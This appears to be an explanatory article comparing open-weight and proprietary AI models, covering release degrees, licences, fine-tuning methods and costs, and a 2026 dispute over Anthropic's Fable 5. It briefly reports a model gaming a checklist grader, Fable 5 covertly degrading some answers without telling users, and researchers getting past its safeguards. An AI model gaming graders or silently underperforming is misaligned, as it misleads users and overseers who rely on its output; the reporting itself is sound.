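# Open-Weight and Proprietary AI Models: Customization, Competition and Release Decisions Since 2025

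## What open-weight, open-source and proprietary models are

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Some developers publish the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, inspect and change the model. Others keep the file private and sell access to the model's output. Whether to publish capable models, and whether governments should share that decision with developers, has become a major dispute in AI policy.

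The dispute over open-weight models intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published, argues that downloadable models strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier, but acknowledges that developers lose control of a model once they release it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and did not sign, responded that it had never sought a ban. It wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before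 release.

People use "open" to mean several different things. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds), even if the developer doesn't disclose how it produced them. Open-source is a stricter standard, which requires the developer to also supply the code, sufficiently detailed information about the training data, and legal permission to study, modify and share the model. Only the developer or its partners have the weights of a proprietary, or closed, model. Everyone else uses it through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers.

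### From training to an answer

Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training algorithms set these values by adjusting them whenever the model makes mistakes; people don't write them by hand. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through its layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a unit of text, often part of a word). The weights contain what the model has learned about subjects such as grammar or chemistry. People describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which in practice means its number of weights. Someone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it, but cannot simply read the file to find out which texts the developer trained the model on.

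Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Published weights are appealing largely because recipients get the trained model without paying to build it.

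Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. Post-training needs far less computation than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training, on a cluster of 1,024 chips, for Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The paper puts the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour.

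Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed; the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Where the model runs makes a practical difference. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers diagnosing sick cassava plants by pointing a phone's camera at a leaf. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so it works without a connection, the photo stays on the phone, and there is no charge. If the farmers used a proprietary model instead, the app would send the photo to the developer's servers, with a key identifying the account. The developer's software could screen the request before running the model and returning a diagnosis, and the developer would charge by the token. The farmers could use a much larger model this way, but they would need a signal, and they would have to trust the company with their photos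 and rely on it to keep the service running.

### Total and active parameters

Few open-weight models near the frontier would fit on a phone, but their stated size can be misleading because some use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A dense model uses every parameter to produce every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers don't assign subjects to the experts; the division of labour emerges in training. The total parameter count includes everything in the file, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion total parameters and about 40 billion active ones, according to *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026). Some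 model names include both counts, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones.

The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 753 gigabytes, so a user needs at least ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. The number of active parameters determines how much computation the model does. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, which comes to about 80 billion for GLM-5.2, compared with 1.5 trillion for a dense model of the same size. The mixture-of-experts design therefore suits a company that owns many chips and serves many customers, and it has spread quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face,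 the main site for sharing open-weight models, found a sevenfold growth in mixture-of-experts designs.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call weights on their own "inert", since only people with capital, computing power and engineers can run a large model. Everyone else can use an inference host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware and sells access through an API. For the customer, this is much like using a closed model, except that several hosts can offer the same model and the customer can take the weights elsewhere.

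### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. The table below covers the degrees of openness that matter most to customers. Its first four examples come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Degree of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
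|---|---|---|
| App only | Use the model inside the developer's own product | Midjourney v7 (images) |
| API | Build software that sends requests to the model | Claude 4 |
| API with hosted fine-tuning | Train a variant on the developer's machines, without receiving its weights | GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and alter the model on any suitable hardware | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights with data and code | Examine the training as well, and repeat or change any stage of it | Olmo 3 |

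These labels describe individual models, so one company can release more than one kind. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5 and publishes the weights of gpt-oss. Some models fall between categories. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) places Nvidia's Nemotron models between the last two rows because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

Ai2 published nearly everything behind Olmo 3, including the weights, the exact mix of about six trillion tokens used for pretraining, the larger pool they came from, the code for processing data and training, the logs, and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A researcher can start from the middle of training and change the later stages, or trace a piece of the model's reasoning back to the text it learned from. Ettinger and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well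 as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 of the same size, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Both models are much smaller than GLM-5.2, though, and no fully open model has yet matched the largest open-weight ones.

### What "open source" requires

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition carries over four freedoms from software: anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the parameters, the complete code used to process the data and to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

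The developer may withhold training data it cannot share, but it must describe all the data it used and list where others can find or buy the rest. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative defends this exception with the example of medical AI, where privacy rules prevent a developer from sharing patients' records. It also notes that laws permitting training on data often limit resharing it. Critics want unrestricted access to all training data, because without it outsiders cannot fully reproduce or audit a model. The Initiative replies that requiring this would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems that can be trained on open data alone.

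Most downloadable models do not meet even the compromise definition. When volunteers tried it out, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The Initiative presents these results as part of its drafting process, not as certifications. In August 2026, Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

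*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases against 24 indicators of disclosure about pretraining. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the training data, five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it, and none provided the training code. The open-weight group averaged 5.19 points out of 24 and the open-source group 16.07, but part of that gap is built in, because Islam and Zaman sorted the models by whether code and data were available. The decline in disclosure within model families is more informative. The first Llama report named its data sources and the share of each, but the later ones the paper examined did not. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. Downloads have also shifted away from models with disclosed, available training data, whose share fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and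 colleagues.

Critics accuse a company of "openwashing" when it takes credit for openness while withholding much of what the word implies. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the practice as using talk of openness for reputational or legal benefit. Meta has been the usual target because it called Llama open source while withholding the training data and restricting what users may do. The criticism of the label seems right, but the weights are still useful without the training data. A business can run Llama on its own servers or adapt it to its own documents without that data, and the Open Source Initiative says that practitioners do not necessarily use training data when they modify a model.

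The lack of training data mainly affects people who want to study the model. Ettinger and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning research. If an open-weight model has already seen the test questions in training, rewarding it at random can appear to work as well as rewarding correct answers. Without the training data, a researcher can't directly rule out that the model has seen the questions.

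### What a licence can control

Developers who publish a model's weights can still set legal conditions on their use. Lambert separates permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, from custom ones that add conditions. Permissive licences, which DeepSeek and gpt-oss use, let anyone modify and sell the model if they keep the licence notice. Custom licences may require businesses above a revenue threshold to sign a separate agreement, require a label such as "Built with Llama", or forbid certain uses. Courts have considered hardly any of these conditions, and Lambert says the branding rules have mostly not been followed.

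Such terms can influence an established company, which has lawyers, customers and something to lose, but they do little to restrain an anonymous user with a copy on a private machine. The developer first has to find the copy, and the signatories of the July 2026 letter concede that modified versions are hard to trace. The legal basis is also uncertain. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights. If copyright does not cover them, a developer would have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only those who agreed to the terms. Someone who got the file from a third party may not have agreed to them.

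Revoking a licence has the same limits. Tan and colleagues point out that Llama's terms are explicitly revocable and that Meta can impose stricter ones on future models, or stop releasing them. Revocation might oblige a law-abiding company to stop using the model, but it would not delete existing copies. As The Next Web observes, a file that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be withdrawn the way a product can be taken off the market. The developer of a closed model can restrict its use without relying on the law, through measures that do not work on a downloaded copy. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic's automated systems screen requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and that the company can shut down accounts.

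### Before 2025

OpenAI published the weights of its early language models, but from GPT-3 (2020) onwards it and much of the industry kept them private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) records two explanations for the change, that open release had become unwise and that companies stopped sharing weights just as the models became worth money. Meta released the weights of LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. The French start-up Mistral followed with Mistral 7B in September and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in December. EleutherAI's Pythia (April 2023) and Ai2's first OLMo (February 2024) also came with data and code, chiefly for research. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and competed with the proprietary models of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, V3 in December 2024 and R1,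 its reasoning model, in January 2025.

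## What users can change in each kind of model

People adapt language models in ways that range from rewriting the instructions to retraining every weight. A customer of a closed model can change the instructions as freely as someone running a model's weights on a private server. Changing the model itself requires either the weights or a service that the developer chooses to offer, and OpenAI is closing its service for doing so.

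### Instructions and retrieved documents

The cheapest method changes only the text that the model receives, not its weights. A customer can write detailed instructions, include a few worked examples, or have software search documents and add the relevant passages to each question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The customer pays for the extra input tokens on every request, but needs no training data and can correct a mistake by editing a sentence.

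Careful instructions can make a model much more accurate. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published by the AI start-up Thinking Machines in June 2026, describes tests of GPT, Claude and Gemini versions by researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. The models did six tasks from an investor's day, such as deciding whether a news article was relevant and finding where the boilerplate in an email began. They averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task, and better instructions from the firm's experts raised that to the mid-70s. For example, it helped to have the models sort articles into three groups instead of two, because a small company's stock market listing is financially relevant but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies.

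Automatic methods for improving the prompts brought no further gain. The investors found the judgments easy to make but hard to explain, and a prompt can only contain what someone can put into words.

### Hosted fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Users can instead fine-tune a model by training it on examples. In supervised fine-tuning, these are inputs paired with good answers, much like those the developer used in post-training. This method suits work with a settled style or format, such as sorting support tickets into a firm's own categories. With a hosted service for a closed model, the customer uploads the examples, and the vendor trains the customized model, charges for both training and use, and keeps the weights. Someone with an open-weight model can run the same kind of training on their own or rented chips and keep the resulting weights.

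Most of this training need not touch the original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, freezes them and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and LoRA replaces each one with

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ is the frozen original, A and B are two thin matrices that the training adjusts, r is the rank (how thin they are), and α is a constant that scales the correction. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter trains 131,072 in all, or 0.8% of the original count. Multiplying B by A gives a correction for all 16.8 million entries, but a restricted one, because every row of it is a mixture of the same 16 rows. B starts out filled with zeros, so the model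 initially behaves exactly as it did before.

For the matrix above, LoRA trains only 0.8% as many weights as full fine-tuning but still needs roughly two-thirds of the computation, about 34 million multiplications per token instead of 50 million. Full fine-tuning requires about three multiplications per weight for each token: one to produce the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how the weight should change. LoRA avoids only the last of these for the frozen weights.

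Whether LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning depends mostly on how much the model has to learn. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared the two on Llama and Qwen models, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. It also did worse when the researchers attached adapters only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper had recommended. Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in this result. Baseten, an inference host with a similar interest, reports the same on production tasks such as writing clinical notes.

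LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways. A user who relies on abilities outside the training task would have to test those separately.

### Full fine-tuning and its memory needs

Full fine-tuning takes the same kind of examples but adjusts every weight. It makes most sense for someone with a very large dataset. The main obstacle is memory. In a common set-up, training needs 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 bytes to run the model. The 16 bytes hold a working copy of the weight (2 bytes), the direction in which it should change (2 bytes), a more precise copy (4 bytes), and two running averages that steady the training (8 bytes). With LoRA, only the adapter's weights need the full 16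 bytes, and a rank-16 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million weights.

| Use of an 8-billion-parameter model | Minimum memory |
|---|---|
| Run it at 16 bits per weight | 16 GB |
| Run it at 4 bits per weight | 4 GB |
| Train a rank-16 adapter on the 16-bit model | about 17 GB |
| Train a rank-16 adapter on the 4-bit model (QLoRA) | about 5 GB |
| Fine-tune every weight | about 128 GB |

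Real use takes more memory, since the text being processed also takes up space. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* puts the memory needed for QLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model at 8 to 12 GB. A single gaming graphics card can still train an adapter for a model of this size, while full fine-tuning needs at least two 80 GB data-centre chips. Customers of a closed model cannot fully fine-tune it on their own.

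### Reinforcement learning on the user's own tasks

Some tasks, such as writing code that must pass tests, have no single correct answer to copy, but their results are easy to check. For these tasks, the user can supply questions and a grader, which is a program that scores the model's answers. The model generates several answers to each question, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that scored above the average for that question. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the same procedure for the company's closed reasoning models, with a grader that the customer programs.

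Reinforcement learning needs only small adapters. In a typical run, a thousand-token answer receives one score, which provides roughly one bit of information. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, so the scores provided about 320,000 bits in total. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, performed as well as full fine-tuning with about 3 million parameters.

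The computation is still expensive because the model has to write all those answers. At 1,000 tokens each, the run involves 320 million tokens. Thinking Machines charges $0.60 per million tokens for generating text with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and $0.44 for training on it, according to its November 2026 price list, *Models & Pricing*, so the run would cost about $330. On Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, it would cost about $18,000.

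A poor grader can also spoil the result, because the model learns whatever earns points. When Thinking Machines trained its open-weight model, Inkling, to answer difficult questions, one grader scored the answers against a checklist. A model can score well on the checklist by listing many facts that might be relevant, so the company added a second grader that searched the web and penalised false claims.

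### Compression

Compression makes a model cheaper to run but adds no knowledge or skills. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, which introduces small rounding errors. It shrinks an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 GB to 4 GB, small enough for a cheap laptop's graphics card. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) tested five models of about this size on a 6 GB card, using 100 questions about Turkish documents. The most accurate model answered 75% correctly and took about 24 seconds per question.

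Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends it for passing on multi-step reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, but warns that the gain is small when the smaller model is already nearly as good as the larger one.

Customers cannot compress a closed model. They can switch to a smaller one if the developer sells it.

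### Tinker and the services for closed models

Renting chips solves the memory problem, but the user still has to coordinate them and recover when one fails. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, built its first product, Tinker, to handle that work. Tinker is an API for fine-tuning open-weight models. According to eWeek's *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*, it opened to selected users on 1 October 2025 and was initially free. The company dropped the waiting list that December.

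To train a model with Tinker, the user writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and controls the training. The program supplies the data, the tests and the loss function (the formula that measures how far the model's output is from what the user wants). The forward_backward function runs the data through the model and calculates how the adapter's weights should change, and optim_step changes them. The sample function generates text, which the user's program can grade for reinforcement learning, and save_state stores the progress. Thinking Machines runs these operations on its own chips and handles hardware failures. The user can switch to a different base model by changing one line of the program.

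Earlier services gave customers less control. According to Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, OpenAI's fine-tuning APIs accepted a customer's data but trained on it with OpenAI's algorithm. That arrangement is convenient for standard jobs but doesn't let customers try new training methods.

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation states that the service trains only LoRA adapters. The training data also passes through another company's servers, but users can download the trained weights and run them with any host that supports the base model. A simple job, such as one pass over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, costs $4.40 on Qwen3-8B or $320 on Kimi K3.1-Pro. Other companies also sell managed training for open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists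 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several versions of Qwen among the additions.

The equivalent services for closed models were patchy by late 2026:

- **OpenAI** stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026 and will run no new training jobs for existing ones after 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires its base. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that date is 14 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, a reasoning model that customers could train by reinforcement.
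- **Microsoft**, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry service, moved the other way. In May 2026 Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though only to customers it approves.
- **Google** offers supervised fine-tuning of some Gemini models, but newer models have not always been ready in time. In April 2026 a customer asked on Google's forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, how to replace fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down in June, and the customer could not yet fine-tune any successor. Google seems to have closed the gap since: StreamingMeme, a news aggregator, carried a headline about fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro.
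- **Anthropic** leaves fine-tuning to Amazon. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service for what was then Anthropic's smallest model. Shankaran, who runs a software company, writes that this was still the only way to fine-tune any Claude model in 2026, by which time Claude 3 Haiku was several generations old.

A business that trains a closed model has to start again when the vendor withdraws it, and the replacement may not be trainable at all. Tinker's list, by contrast, includes some of the largest recent open-weight models.

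### Customized models against general ones

The Bridgewater study is the most detailed recent comparison of a customized open-weight model with general closed ones. After changing the prompts stopped improving results, the researchers used Tinker to train Qwen3-235B on the same six tasks. The trained model averaged 84.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the best closed model. It made 30% fewer mistakes and cost 13.8 times less to run per task. The firm's investors had wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in their daily work.

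Reaching that accuracy depended as much on the training method as on better labels. The first labels came from non-experts and were often wrong. The researchers trained a model on those labels, then sent Bridgewater's experts only the examples where its answers differed from the labels. Standard reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, still below the best closed model with a good prompt. The final method alternated between tasks one batch at a time, used a different loss function, and penalised the model for drifting too far from its best earlier version. Removing any one of these three brought accuracy back down to between 72% and 75%.

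The result calls for caution. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines earns its revenue from Tinker and that Bridgewater is a customer, and The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from an internal evaluation. The 13.8-fold saving covers only the cost of running the model. It excludes the cost of the experts' time and the training runs, which a firm would recover only by processing many documents.

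*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports a bigger advantage for fine-tuning, but also shows how much of it can come from following a format. The fine-tuned model, small enough to run locally in compressed form, had to assign sensitive documents to a fixed list of 51 subcategories. It beat leading general models by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main benchmark and by 7.4 points on real-world data. GPT-5 lost points partly because it returned subcategory names that weren't on the list. Fine-tuning improved on the base model by 8.7 points at choosing the broad category and by 29.2 points at using the prescribed subcategories. Software that accepts only names from the list might recover some of that second gain without training.

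Fine-tuning sometimes lets a small open-weight model match a proprietary one but not beat it. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tested how well models turn English sentences into formulas of a logic that describes what agents can bring about over time. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.844, and GPT-5.4, with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.856. The gap is about three of the 218 test sentences, too few to show that either model is better. Another AI model did the grading, and it agreed only moderately well with human experts. A similar score is still a good result for users who want to keep the work on a private machine.

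Training helps most when the base model has seen little of the subject. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code in FORM, a programming language for algebra in physics. After training on 4,633 programs that the researchers had checked by running them, the model beat an open-weight model with 756 billion parameters by more than 20 points. The study did not test closed models, because of the cost and because their developers can change them without notice.

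Some of the savings in these comparisons come from using a small model, not from customizing it. *AgentFloor* (2026) ran Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B, without extra training, on 30 tasks that require software tools. Gemma completed about 60% of its attempts, the same as GPT-5, and each success cost about a fifteenth as much on a desktop Mac and about a third as much on a rented data-centre chip. A business considering fine-tuning should first check whether an ordinary small model already does the job. Bloomberg's head of AI strategy, Amanda Stent, similarly argues in ITPro's *The pros and cons of open source AI for business* that in production a model's performance matters more than whether it is open.

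*MedMeta* (2026) compared how well Google's Gemma and MedGemma, a version with additional medical training, wrote the conclusions of medical meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones). MedGemma did better when both models worked from memory. Once they received the source studies, neither medical experts nor AI judges found a significant difference. For this task, a good search system would have helped more than a specialised model.

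Specialised training can make a model worse at the subject it was trained for. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. The researchers traced the problem to components that respond to jargon, which the training had made too influential. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning about real experiments, four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general models. The models also differed in size and training, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of specialisation alone.

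AI ethicist Nell Watson tells ITPro that fine-tuned open models often win because "specificity beats scale". Her explanation fits Bridgewater's document sorting and the FORM programs, where the job was narrow and the examples contained something the general models lacked. It doesn't fit the medical results, because medicine is a broad subject that general models have already been trained on extensively, and a search can supply much of what is missing.

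### Side effects, upkeep and hardware

Training a model for one job can make it worse at others and can weaken the refusals its developer trained into it. *MeditronFO* (2026) gave six open models medical training and retested them on general benchmarks, where the average score fell for four of them. The Swiss model Apertus-70B dropped from 53.6% to 42.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 13.4 points. Most of the loss was on a test of following precise instructions, such as a word limit, which would matter to a hospital that needs its reports in a fixed form. *EdgeLoRA* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a version of Llama trained for mathematics.

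An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, so software can limit the damage by switching the adapter on for the special task and off for everything else. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, proposes mixing the specialised data into pretraining instead, though few users can afford pretraining. The method reduced forgetting and improved results in chemistry, music and mathematical proofs. In fields far from ordinary web text, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way beat a conventional one with 3 billion.

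Customized models also need maintenance. An adapter fits only the matrices it was trained with, so a user who moves to a better base model has to train a new adapter. The user can reuse the examples and the grader but has to repeat the tests, and may need to adjust a recipe as delicate as Bridgewater's. On 12 June 2026, the same month the Bridgewater study came out, Tinker retired one version of Qwen3-235B and every Llama model it offered. Users who had downloaded their adapters could still run them elsewhere but could no longer train those models on Tinker. Mark Scrivens, who heads the British arm of the IT company FPT, told ITPro that a business running an open model goes from "AI user to operator". It needs its own staff to watch for declining performance and security problems, a job the vendor of a closed model would otherwise do.

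The largest open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per parameter, so Moonshot had compressed the model before publishing it. Holding it in memory takes twenty 80 GB chips. Fine-tuning all of its weights, at 16 bytes each, would take about 45 terabytes of memory, or 560 such chips.

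Smaller models near the frontier are still expensive to keep running. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints* offers a 4-bit version of the 975-billion-parameter Inkling on eight dedicated chips for $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month. Thinking Machines charges $4.05 per million output tokens for the same model on shared machines. On output charges alone, a customer would have to average almost 10 million output tokens an hour before the dedicated chips became cheaper. Sharing also works for customized models, because a host can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each customer.

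## The argument over dependence on closed tools

Running an open-weight model takes hardware and staff that a closed service provides. Advocates of open models accept that cost because a customer of a closed service depends on one company's decisions about data, prices, model behaviour and access. Several of their arguments were tested in practice in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

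### Control of data

A business that uses a closed model has to send its documents, code or customer records to someone else's servers, where it cannot check what happens to them. Advocates of open-weight models conclude that organisations with sensitive data should be able to run a capable model on their own machines.

Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 gave large customers a reason to worry about depending on closed tools, because the company insisted on keeping their data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic defended the rule as a way to study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) but admitted that it hurt the company with customers. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) describes reports that Microsoft limited its employees' use of the model while its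 lawyers reviewed the policy.

A contract can, however, offer much of the same protection as a private copy. According to The Free Press Journal, Microsoft's staff could still use the other Claude models because those ran under an agreement to retain no data. Anthropic also said that it would delete the Fable 5 data after 30 days in almost all cases and would not train on it. A customer who rents an open-weight model from an inference host still sends every request to another company. But a vendor can change the contract terms for its next model, as Anthropic did here, and leave customers to choose between their own data rules and the best model available.

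Pricing can lead people to give up more data. Tan and colleagues point out that using a model through the API with open-source tools costs several times more than subscribing to the vendor's own coding agent, which runs the same model. The subscription runs inside the vendor's software, which captures the programmer's instructions, corrections and source code.

Some experts worry about the privacy of open-weight models too. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns that users might not know whether such models "phone home" with their data. Weights cannot send data by themselves, so the risk comes from the software that runs them or from giving the model tools with internet access. An organisation that hosts its own copy can block those connections.

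### Changes and withdrawals by the vendor

The vendor of a closed model can alter it or switch it off, and a business built on that model cannot prevent it. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays as it was, so advocates of open weights argue that anything important should run on weights the user holds.

Anthropic designed Fable 5 to give weaker answers, without telling users, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The model openly passed cybersecurity and biology requests to a less powerful one instead. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the policy on AI development requests appeared in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. Anthropic estimated that this policy affected about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protests, the company apologised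 and said it would make the limits visible, though it kept them in place.

Two days later, customers lost the model altogether. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. According to The Next Web, the directive was the first export-control measure aimed at specific AI models instead of chips.

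The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the controls had been lifted. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

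Defenders of closed services can fairly say that the harm was limited. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes, so customers had a fallback. Central control also helps safety, since it let Anthropic repair a safeguard for every user at once. A private copy of an open-weight model would have kept working, but officials could still have forbidden companies to use it or hosts to offer it. If they had not, its owner would have had time to test a replacement before switching.

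The hidden limits are harder to defend, because customers can't work around a restriction they don't know about. Fixed weights solve that problem only for people who run the model themselves, since an inference host can compress a model or change its standing instructions without telling anyone.

### Lock-in

As a company builds its prompts, software and fine-tuned models around one vendor, leaving becomes more expensive, and the vendor can raise prices or drop features with less risk of losing the customer. OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service showed the danger, because customers who had trained GPT models there cannot take the weights elsewhere. Advocates of open-weight models conclude that businesses should build on models that several hosts can run.

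The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly thinks dependence on closed tools is deepening. Citing the developer Drew Breunig, he argues that each new frontier model has more of its personality and defaults trained into the weights, where customers cannot edit them, so the model becomes "an appliance you rent". Breunig himself has started using the Chinese open-weight models GLM and Kimi. He says he did so because they follow instructions better inside software his team wrote, not to save money.

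But O'Reilly also gives the best reason to doubt that open weights would solve the problem of dependence. He argues that a market stays open when customers can easily swap one part for another. Unix spread in the 1980s under a proprietary licence because people could add small tools to it through standard connections. OpenOffice had public code but was built as one large block, and it never attracted much of a community. For AI, he puts more hope in shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created so that any application could connect to any data source or tool. His colleague Addy Osmani says that almost nobody he works with touches the weights, though they constantly rewrite the software around the model.

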